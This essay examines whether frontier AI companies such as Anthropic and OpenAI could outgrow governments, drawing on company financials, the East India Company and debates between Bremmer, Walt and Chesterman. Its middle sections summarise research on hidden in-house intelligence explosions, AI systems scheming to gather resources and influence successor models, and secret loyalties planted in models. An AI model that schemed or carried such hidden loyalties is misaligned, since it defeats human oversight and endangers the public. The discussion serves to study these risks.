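# Could AI companies become more powerful than governments?

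## The concern and its historical precedent

Frontier AI companies develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. All three are based in the United States, sell worldwide, and know far more about their own systems than any regulator does. Scholars, politicians and some technology executives now ask whether firms in this position could become more powerful than governments.

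The concern has two parts. The first is power concentration, a shift of economic, political or coercive power to so few people or organisations that others can no longer check them. The second is poor regulator visibility, meaning that governments cannot find out which AI systems exist, what they can do or how people use them. Adam Segal raises both in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He argues that AI companies' influence is becoming comparable in some respects to that of countries, and that the companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness could catch governments unprepared.

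These problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. A government may understand an AI system well and still be unable to restrain a company that runs it from another country. Or it may have all the legal power it needs but not know where to use it.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Internal deployment means the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before or instead of public release. For example, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its own code base, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise*. A regulator who monitors only released products would miss this kind of work.

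The comparison also depends on which government is meant. A home state is the state whose law directly binds a frontier AI company, in practice the United States or China. Its officials can demand documents, bring prosecutions and, in the last resort, send police to a data centre. A dependent state uses frontier AI supplied by companies based elsewhere. It can fine a supplier or block a service within its borders, but the supplier can also leave. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content rules. Most states are dependent. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for all other countries.

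### Three kinds of power

Economic power is control over revenue, capital and the inputs that others need. A company would have more of it than a state if the state could not tax or regulate the company without hurting itself more than the company. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms, had each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over a year. Anthropic's reach is therefore already wide, but $100,000 is a small expense for firms of that size, and the figure doesn't measure how badly any of them would suffer if the service stopped.

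Political power is the ability to shape rules and to influence who makes them. In this sense, a company would be more powerful than a state if lawmakers could no longer pass a law the company opposed. Election spending is the most visible route to such power, but Segal points out that companies could also set technical and safety standards before governments act, which would limit what governments can later require.

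Coercive power is the ability to force others to comply, by violence or by disabling systems they depend on. A company would surpass a state in this respect if it could defy the state's courts and police, or compel its government to act. No AI company is anywhere near being able to do either in the United States or China. Segal warns that if the companies build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, they could launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power.

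Money can buy some political influence and perhaps, eventually, some means of coercion. But Gautam Mukunda notes in a Bloomberg column that wealth differs from power, because everyone can become richer at once, while one party gains power only when another loses it. He gives the example of a 2026 summit of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, where AI executives sat with heads of government as equals. The executives were there by invitation, which the hosts could have withheld. The companies' size, although startling, is therefore not enough to establish how powerful they are.

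### How large the companies are

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first leading model developer to do so, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. To list, it had to file public accounts, though quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited. OpenAI is still private and has not published its latest figures in a public filing. They come from anonymous descriptions of a presentation to investors, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

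Many reports quote a run rate, which is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion, so the run rate depends heavily on the period chosen.

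| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Run rate | about $68 billion (third quarter times four) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation | about $1.75 trillion (first day's closing price) | $1.25 trillion (private funding round) |
| Basis | company filing, interim figures | unnamed sources, unaudited |
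| Reported by | Gulf News, PYMNTS | The Straits Times, EconoTimes, PYMNTS |

The two companies also count revenue differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Google has no column because its AI work is part of a much larger business that earns most of its money from advertising.

Valuations need even more caution. Business Standard explains that at $78 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, and about $1.4 trillion including employee stock options and other reserved shares. On the first day of trading, its value briefly reached about $2 trillion, then fell by about $250 billion before the close.

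Anthropic's nearest equivalent to capital spending is what it has promised to pay others. The company has disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of this extends to 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. Anthropic therefore depends on rapid growth or fresh capital, and some of that capital comes from its own suppliers. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the firms that bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

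Under the structure in the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, but they own only about a tenth of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A separate trust elects a majority of the board.

### Fairer comparisons with states

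Commentators often compare company valuations to a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at Daily Maverick, put the combined valuation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, which he described as about the size of India's or Japan's GDP.

Comparing a company's valuation with a country's GDP is misleading because a valuation is the price investors put today on all the profits they expect the company ever to make, while GDP is the value that everyone working in the country adds in a single year. It is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's annual salary.

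GDP is best compared with a company's value added, which is roughly its revenue minus what it buys from other firms, so revenue is a rough upper limit. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Even if all of that revenue were value added, the two companies would account for less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Comparing GDP with their combined valuation of about $3 trillion instead makes them look nearly thirty times larger.

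Their true value added is lower, since both companies buy a lot of compute from others. OpenAI, the extreme case, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so its value added for the quarter was positive only if its wages and the depreciation of its own equipment exceeded $10.9 billion.

Revenue is better compared with tax receipts. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, about fifty times what the two companies earn together. But most governments collect less than Anthropic's $68 billion. Even this comparison makes Anthropic look stronger than it is, because a government can compel payment, while Anthropic has to win customers and currently spends more than they pay.

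In AI research, however, private spending far exceeds public spending. Segal reports that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The years differ, and not all private investment is research, but a ratio of about 33 to 1 is large enough to allow for both problems. Although the companies are small compared with the economies of large states, they are very large compared with those states' budgets for AI research. So far, the numbers support the worry about visibility better than the worry about size.

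### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading venture and came to hold many of the powers of a government. Mukunda recounts that it minted coins, ran courts and commanded an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, whose soldiers swore allegiance to the Company rather than the Crown. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it raised them during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held shares in the Company or received payments from it.

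As early as 1759, Robert Clive, the Company commander whose victory at Plassey had opened Bengal to British rule, urged the elder William Pitt to have the Crown take over. According to Chandra's *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (1932), Pitt hesitated partly because he feared that Indian revenue would make the Crown rich enough to endanger liberty at home. Parliament at first settled for a share of the money, and from 1767 the Company kept its territories and paid the state £400,000 a year.

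The East India Company's finances collapsed in 1772, when war, famine and generous dividends left it more than a million pounds short. The next year it asked Parliament for a loan of £1.5 million. Parliament used the occasion to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal and, for the first time, gave ministers regular information about the Company's business.

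The amended bill, which survives as the *British Regulating Act*, gave ministers only a narrow view of the Company's affairs. The directors had fourteen days after receiving letters from India to send copies of the passages on revenue to the Treasury and those on civil and military affairs to a secretary of state. Commercial matters stayed private. The larger gap was that ministers did not see the orders the directors sent back, so they could read about a decision only after someone had carried it out. Chandra calls this a half measure. Parliament closed the gap in 1781 by requiring copies of outgoing administrative dispatches as well. It also obliged the Company to obey the government on war, peace and dealings with other powers, but Chandra judges that ministerial control remained nominal.

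Events proved him right. When the House of Commons resolved to recall the governor-general, Warren Hastings, the Company's directors agreed but its shareholders refused. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed a bill to put the Company's whole government of India under seven commissioners named by Parliament. The Bank of England and other corporations objected because they feared for their own charters, and many people dreaded what politicians would do with so many Indian appointments to hand out. The bill passed the Commons, but the King used his influence to have the Lords reject it.

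William Pitt the Younger succeeded in 1784 with a milder measure, the India Act, which created a Board of Control of up to six ministers and other privy councillors. According to Foster (1917), *The India Board (1784-1858)*, the Board could see all the Company's papers, and no dispatch on non-commercial business could leave without its approval. It could rewrite a draft and require the directors to send the new version. The Company kept its trade and the right to appoint and dismiss its own staff. The Company also helped to shape the Act. Pitt's original bill would have let ministers send orders on any question of government without the directors' knowledge. After the directors protested, Pitt limited secret orders to matters of war and peace and routed them through a committee of three directors.

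The Board now had access to everything, but reading it all was difficult. It began with a staff of eleven, including three clerks and two messengers. Officials gave up a plan to send the King copies of all drafts, alterations and directors' minutes after about two years because the papers were "too voluminous". The Board also had only fourteen days to return each draft, which proved far too short, so the Company began showing it early versions unofficially. This worked smoothly, but it may have weakened the Board's oversight. The Company's secretary testified in 1852 that more than half of these early versions came back unchanged, and that the Board altered no more than 5 per cent of the formal drafts. Those figures could mean that the Board had already settled its objections in private, or that it relied on the Company's experts and seldom had grounds to disagree.

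When the two sides disagreed, the Board prevailed, but slowly. A dispute over Major Hart's claim for rice supplied to the army lasted from 1808 to 1816 and ended only when a court ordered the directors to sign. The government gained full control after the Indian uprising of 1857, when Parliament passed the *Government of India Act* of 1858. The Act transferred the powers of both the Company and the Board to a secretary of state, and the Crown took over the army and the territory. Ministers gained access to incoming letters eight years after the Bengal tax grant of 1765, access to outgoing letters after sixteen years, a veto after nineteen and ownership after ninety-three.

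### Where the comparison fails

The Company never overpowered its home state. It did overpower states in India, and the British takeover of 1858 did not give those states their power back. Anyone who draws comfort from the precedent is looking at it from London. A dependent state today has more reason to look at it from Bengal, although no AI company governs territory or, as Mukunda concedes, has a quarter of a million people under arms. (He adds that in an age of drones it might not need them.)

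The Company's legal position also differed from that of today's AI companies. It held a monopoly under a royal charter that reserved the Crown's sovereignty and came up for renewal. Parliament could use each renewal to demand new terms, as it could with the loan request of 1773. Frontier AI companies have no such charter, compete with one another, and don't have to turn to the state when they run short of money. Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion from investors in its public offering. Modern legislatures can regulate a company at any time, but they have to find the political will without a charter deadline to prompt them.

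The East India Company was also easier to inspect than an AI company. It governed by letter, so an official at the Board of Control who read the letters knew what it had ordered. An official would learn less from an AI company's documents, because even specialists find it hard to predict which capabilities a new model will have. Someone would also have to test the system.

The largest difference between the East India Company and AI companies may be speed. The Company had traded for 165 years before it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and Parliament took another eight years to ask for copies of its correspondence. Anthropic is five years old, and its quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in one year.

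## The case that AI companies could become more powerful than states

People who think AI companies could become more powerful than states argue that the companies control a technology governments increasingly need, understand it better than officials do, and improve it faster than legislatures can act. They seldom claim that the companies are already rich enough to overtake states. Some expect one company to pull far ahead suddenly and in secret. Others expect governments to lose power gradually, as they come to depend on a few suppliers too heavily to refuse them.

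### The technopolar thesis

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known version of this argument in "The Technopolar Moment", an article published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Analysts describe the world as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to how many states dominate it. Bremmer (2021) explained in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* that in a technopolar world, big technology companies are geopolitical actors themselves.

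Bremmer writes that states have been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, and that their power has rested on control of territory. But more and more of life now takes place online, where companies write the rules, decide who can take part and design the algorithms that determine what people see. Bremmer calls this a form of sovereignty over "digital space". He concludes that people should start to think of the biggest technology companies "as similar to states", a line highlighted in Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021).

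Bremmer's main example was what followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In his own summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he points out that Facebook and Twitter quickly banned President Trump, as did several payment and shopping services. Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No government ordered any of this, and Bremmer contrasts the companies' speed with the weak response of Congress and the courts. The episode shows that companies can shut a sitting president out of services that millions of people use, but not that the ban had a lasting effect, since Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

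Bremmer's 2025 follow-up, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, gives a stronger example, in which a company's decision affected a military operation. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied its Starlink satellite internet within days and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces. Musk refused, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change his mind. But Ukraine was a dependent state under invasion, with few alternatives, and the United States, where SpaceX is based, tried to persuade Musk rather than compel him.

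Bremmer also argues that today's technology companies differ from the East India Company because they created the space they rule, while earlier corporate giants operated in physical space and through governments. This contrast fits social networks better than AI companies, which need chips, electricity and enormous data centres, all located on some state's territory. Bremmer concedes that states have ways to rein in technology companies, because servers, money and people are within reach of national law. He doubts only that every state would be able and willing to use them. By 2025 he had come to think that a fusion of corporate and state power was a greater danger than companies overpowering governments.

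### From platforms to AI

Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI power paradox* (2023) extended the thesis to AI. Mustafa Suleyman led the AI developer Inflection AI at the time, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. The paradox in the title is that AI changes so fast that it becomes harder to govern the longer governments take to act.

Their case rests partly on the companies' knowledge. They write that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. Because the companies guard their algorithms and computing power, they "alone understand (most of) what they are creating".

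The case also rests on AI advancing faster than governments can regulate it. The European Union took a decade or more to regulate online platforms. By contrast, OpenAI's first large language model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Five years later, the company's GPT-4 reportedly had more than a trillion, over 8,000 times as many. AI can also help build better AI, whereas social networks could not build better versions of themselves. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore predicted that a few private businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. They added that governments might never catch up if they did not do so soon.

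They acknowledge that the leading companies might not stay ahead, since cheap copies and open development could spread the technology to many smaller players. They conclude that the AI revolution will happen outside government either way. That may be right, but if everyone can copy the best models, the companies that made them will lose some control over AI, as states will. The companies' knowledge would give them power over states only if their lead lasted.

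Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to take part in international summits and sign any agreements on AI, but without having the rights of states. They propose this because they believe governments neither understand nor control the technology. The proposal would formalize the kind of status that executives had as guests at the 2026 G7 summit, and it would serve the companies' interests.

Segal restated the argument in 2026 with more evidence about money. He writes that for half a century public funding drove the technologies most important to US power, including nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. A government that pays for research can usually learn what it finds. Most of the money and expertise in AI is private. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every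 country. The United States is probably an exception. The researchers work for one of the companies concerned.

Many leaders of AI companies believe in scaling laws, the idea that models improve at predictable rates as developers add data, computing power and parameters. If those laws continue to hold, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, and countries that lag behind might never catch up because the most advanced systems would be improving themselves. He adds that superintelligence is not a given and that other researchers are more sceptical. He treats the companies as indispensable partners of the state as well as rivals, and urges Washington to build strong relations with them. He has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, but sees no stable balance between companies and government in the United States, citing Anthropic's recent dispute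 with the Pentagon as evidence.

### The fast route

Segal describes what a company with superintelligence might do, but not how it could get that far ahead of everyone else without the government noticing. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) set out one scenario in which this could happen. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Their scenario has four main steps.

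The process begins when a company uses AI to automate AI research. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company has a strong motive to let its best model prepare data, write training code and run experiments. That work produces a better model, which replaces the old one and helps build the next. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Anthropic's report that Claude writes over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions suggests that this step has begun, although writing code is only part of research, and somebody still has to choose the experiments and judge the results.

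Next, the leader's advantage grows. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume that efficiency now triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing power a year later for the same result. Then they suppose that automated research raises the improvement to ninefold a year. Since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, the leading company would make a year's normal progress in six months.

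This only doubles the speed of progress, although they describe it as tripling the rate. Research that went three times as fast would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year and fit a normal year's progress into four months. Even doubling the speed would matter. A rival that started level with the leader but kept improving threefold a year would need three times the leader's computing power to match it after one year, and nine times after two.

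In practice, the rival would probably automate its own research too, which would narrow the gap. But the leader's pace might rise above ninefold, because each new model could be a better researcher than the last. If that effect were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating, which Stix and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. If chip shortages or slow experiments held progress back, the lead might stay small.

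The third step is secrecy. When a company sells access to its best model, competitors can use it too, so a company that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to keep the model to itself. Companies already use some models internally long before they release them. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and completed its voice-copying system Voice Engine more than a year before making it available. In the ninefold example, a six-month delay would amount to a normal year's progress.

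The cost of compute makes complete secrecy harder than this scenario implies. A company like Anthropic has to sell good models, or convince investors that it will, to pay its suppliers. It could sell an older model and use a newer one itself, but customers would leave if a competitor sold something much better. Such secrecy is therefore easiest for a company that is already well ahead or whose investors don't need revenue soon.

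Outsiders might miss the change even if they were looking for it. A government can track chip purchases and data centre construction, but if the gains come from better software, a company can make them with the computers it already has. Stix and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion inside a company might produce no visible warning. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, adds that no rule then required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

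In the last step, the company gains exclusive use of abilities that matter for power, such as cyber offence, strategic planning, persuasion and weapons design. Its advantage depends on how far it is ahead of everyone else. As Forethought points out, a small group would still struggle to take over a country if its opponents had equally good AI. Running many copies of its AI could widen the company's lead. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to afford millions or even billions of AI workers, if the systems do as much with a given amount of computation as a human brain does. The high end of the estimate depends on that assumption, which is far from certain.

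The company might also lose control of its own systems. Stix and colleagues give equal attention to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could use its role in research to gather resources and influence its successors. Neither the state nor the company would then be in charge, and the company's apparent advantage over governments would be worth very little.

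### From a lead to a coup

Forethought examines how someone could turn an advantage in AI into political control. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, resign or warn others, which limits what a leader can attempt. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that limit.

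One risk is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints as well, but managers refuse because these would reduce productivity. Nobody involved intends a coup, but an executive can now give the AI instructions that human staff might have refused to carry out or reported to the press.

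Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. A company's internal systems with this disposition could pass it on to the models they helped build, including models later sold to governments or armed forces. Forethought considers company leaders the likeliest people to attempt this, but says it would have been very difficult in 2025. The deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and secretly altering a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed. Forethought fears that this protection will weaken once AI does the technical work, especially if auditors have less capable AI than the company they audit.

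The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Competition might not prevent it, because rising costs could force developers out of the race and faster research could widen the leader's advantage. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a demanding science test. Access could also narrow inside a company. A responsible developer would restrict a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but senior executives might exempt themselves, which would leave the most dangerous abilities with the few people best placed to misuse them.

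These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research system would find it easier to create secret loyalties, and obedient AI staff would be less likely than people to expose them. Forethought also notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a plotter would not need to control an entire army.

Forethought says, however, that each danger requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Open and secret loyalties become most dangerous only after governments and armed forces have put AI systems into important positions, often with the power to act without human approval. Exclusive access doesn't depend on governments or armed forces using AI this way, so it is the most direct concern about a private company. But the company would still have to turn its technical advantage into control over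 people, buildings and weapons.

A vivid scenario that depends on a long chain of conditions is less likely than readers may realise. If each of the four steps in the fast route, and then a successful move against a state, had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 17 per cent chance of happening. The 70 per cent is invented for illustration, because nobody has good figures for any of these steps. Someone can therefore think each step likely and the outcome unlikely, and still think the outcome serious enough to prevent.

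In such a case, the winner would be one person or a small group, not the company as a whole. The company's other shareholders, directors and employees would lose their influence along with everyone else. Presidents and generals could exploit the same weaknesses, so Forethought's analysis does not single out companies as the threat.

### The slow route

Power could also shift without a secret project or any plan to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) warn that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps in AI development. They compare their hypothesis to what the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell earlier described as "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems". Competition drives the process. Institutions automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated institutions because those are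 faster too.

AI would become cheaper than human workers for a growing range of jobs. Firms that kept paying people to do those jobs would lose business to firms that used AI, and money that once went to wages would go to the owners of AI models and data centres. Governments would lose revenue, because wages are an important source of tax. The US federal government, for example, raises most of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. It could replace the lost revenue by taxing AI companies more heavily, but part of its budget would then depend on a few taxpayers, who could threaten to invest less or move some of their business abroad.

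Governments could also come to depend on AI for their own work. If a ministry lets its experts go because an AI system is usually right, it can no longer recognise and reject the system's bad recommendations, or replace the system quickly. An army that relied on one company for intelligence analysis and planning would have the same problem, with less time to solve it. Stix and colleagues describe this as an unintentional seizure of power, in which governments adopt AI because it is useful and political power passes to the companies that control it.

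Officials might not notice that the systems were serving the public badly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects machine learning to improve our ability to "get what we can measure". A tax office can measure the money it collects and the cases it closes much more easily than its fairness. It would count a system as a success if both figures improved, even if the system treated taxpayers worse.

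This slow route seems more plausible than a coup in one respect, because each step makes sense to the people taking it. But it is a weaker argument that companies will gain power, because in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, control passes from humans to AI systems, and a chief executive facing fierce competition may have as little choice as a minister. It also threatens citizens more clearly than states, because a government that stops needing its citizens' labour does not necessarily become weak. If it can tax a few AI companies and still commands the police, it may lose power relative to the companies but gain power over its own people.

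The process also might not continue for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is hard to reconcile with serious damage to the economy and political institutions, because AI companies need customers with money, investors who trust the future and courts that enforce contracts. If automation undermined those things, it could slow the progress that was causing the damage.

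### How soon could a company match a government's income?

The slow route would become more serious if a single company's revenue approached a large state's. As a useful benchmark, US federal receipts were a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up 3 per cent from $5.24 trillion the year before, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) also puts the earlier year's receipts at $5.2 trillion.

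A company with a revenue run rate of $65 billion, slightly below Anthropic's, would have to grow about 83-fold to match the 2026 receipts. If its revenue multiplies by *g* each year, that would take log(83) / log(*g*) years.

| Revenue growth each year | Years to reach $5.40 trillion | Years if federal receipts keep growing 3 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold | 4.0 | 4.1 |
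| 1.5-fold | 10.9 | 11.8 |

The length of the wait depends far more on the growth rate, which nobody knows, than on the starting point. Starting from Anthropic's $68 billion shortens even the longest wait by only about six weeks.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, but growth that fast can't go on for long. Starting from $65 billion, three years of tenfold annual growth would bring annual revenue to $65 trillion, more than half of world GDP in 2025. A fourth year would bring it to more than five times world GDP. OpenAI's run rate has already gone two months without rising.

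Even $5.40 trillion in revenue would equal roughly a sixth of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion if, as the US Treasury estimates, the 2026 deficit was 6.2 per cent of GDP. To earn that much, the company would need customers who gained enough from AI to pay such sums, a vast supply of chips and electricity, and rivals that didn't force its prices down. It would also need the US government to let it grow, and whether the government would do so is a large part of the question.

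Even if the company reached that level, it would lack the government's powers. It would have to win customers, while the government can compel payment, including from the company. A government can also spend more than it collects. The US government ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), although it has to pay interest on more than $40 trillion of debt.

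Political influence, however, costs much less than $5 trillion. According to Bremmer, Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win the 2024 election. A company with annualized revenue of $65 billion takes in that much in less than two days. It could gain a great deal of influence long before its revenue matched the government's. Even if its revenue did match the government's, it could still have to obey a court order.

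## The case that states and competition will contain the companies

Sceptics have two reasons for doubting that AI companies will overpower governments. One is that states can tax and license companies, cut off their chips and electricity, arrest their executives, and break them up or seize them, while companies can't do these things to states. The other is that AI spreads as rivals catch up and prices fall, and institutions adopt new systems slowly enough to adjust. Either reason could be enough alone, because a state might control a company that had no serious competitors, and competition might keep every company weak even if governments did nothing.

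### What only a state can do

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021, writing that "the smart money would be on states" (reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, 2021). He points out that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups still want the security and self-rule that only a state can give them. After a terrorist attack or a financial crash, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. When states go to war, citizens of nearly every country willingly risk their lives, and no company commands that kind of loyalty.

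Walt also argues that companies depend on rules governments make and enforce. Governments grant them limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, and legal personhood, which lets a company own property and sue. Bremmer himself calls corporations "state creations" and accepts that the growing role of big technology companies is partly a policy choice. Anthropic depends on such rules too. Its founders can outvote the other shareholders with a small minority of the shares only because the law lets companies separate votes from ownership, and its suppliers can rely on its purchase commitments only because courts enforce contracts. A company that defied the state would risk losing its legal protection.

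Walt also wrote in his reply, quoted in the newsletter Thoughts in Between, "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". He was writing about platforms, but the point about physical space applies more strongly to AI companies because they depend so heavily on data centres. A government can refuse a data centre a building permit or limit its power supply. His claim that digital space is optional is less true now. People can leave a social network, but a hospital or an army that has reorganised its work around AI can't easily stop using it.

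Walt's example of state power is Huawei, the Chinese technology manufacturer, which suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because the United States had blocked the sales. The United States could do this because Huawei's suppliers relied on American technology. Most governments don't control a comparable input.

Operating in many countries doesn't free a company from state power. Craig Kafura of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs says in the Star Tribune's *Rash Report* that transnational companies are "beholden to multiple governments". Yahoo's finance app, for instance, disappeared from Apple's Chinese store after government pressure. But a company will make concessions to keep a market as large as China, while a small country that made the same demand might lose the service.

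### Chesterman's qualified view

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, agrees that states are still powerful but is less confident that they will restrain AI companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), he considers the two most drastic measures states could take, breaking up a company and nationalising it.

Governments have often tried to break up technology companies and seldom succeeded. When Chesterman wrote, the US Justice Department was suing Google and Apple, and the Federal Trade Commission had a competition case open against Amazon. The Commission had already failed in actions against Microsoft and Meta. By Chesterman's account, only China has succeeded, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that wiped trillions of dollars off technology companies' share values and left the online retailer Alibaba divided into six entities. He suspects that Washington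 and Brussels would be less willing than Beijing to accept such losses.

His precedent for nationalisation is Britain's takeover of the government of India from the East India Company in 1858. He thinks states could take over AI companies in a similar way if their systems became so important to national security or economic stability that oversight was no longer enough. But he sees no willingness to confront the companies at present. Governments fear holding back innovation or falling behind other countries, and politicians have to run for office in an age of social media.

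Chesterman (2026) returns to the subject in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, an October review of a book on global AI governance, and argues that states and companies have "different kinds of power". States can regulate markets, control strategic supplies and impose costs, while companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States are in a similar position to a medicines regulator, which can keep a dangerous drug off the market but can't invent a safer one.

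This division of labour is normal in most industries and doesn't by itself make companies stronger than states. Carmakers, for example, choose their own designs. But a regulator can usually test a finished car before anyone drives it, while an AI company may use a new model internally as soon as it exists. The power to forbid is much weaker if the important decisions take effect before the state can block them.

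How a state uses its power over AI companies can also change with elections. In January 2025 the Biden administration added export controls on the trained parameters of certain advanced models to its existing controls on chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce this measure, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and moved to rescind it, although it kept and adapted controls on advanced chips. By 2026, the same administration had arranged for government scrutiny of frontier models before release because of worries about cybersecurity. Chesterman notes that this scrutiny was voluntary and that the benchmarking process was classified. The United States had the power to restrict AI companies throughout this period, but its willingness to use that power changed.

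International law gives states even less control over companies. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, United Nations members committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman also cites a UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none.

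### Why states might not use their powers

A government has to know when to use its powers. Police can shut down a data centre within hours, but somebody first has to tell them which one and why. If a company's main advances come from better software, as in the scenario from Stix and colleagues, officials might notice nothing unusual until the company had already used its new abilities. Walt shows that states have more force than companies, but the most serious weakness in his argument is that this force is of little use if officials don't notice the danger.

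Dependent states lack most of these powers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that their access to frontier AI can disappear within days, as customers in allied countries learned in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after a US export directive. That episode supports Walt's argument, since the company complied with its home state. It is much less reassuring for the allies, who had no contractual remedy and can be cut off by a foreign company, a foreign government, or both.

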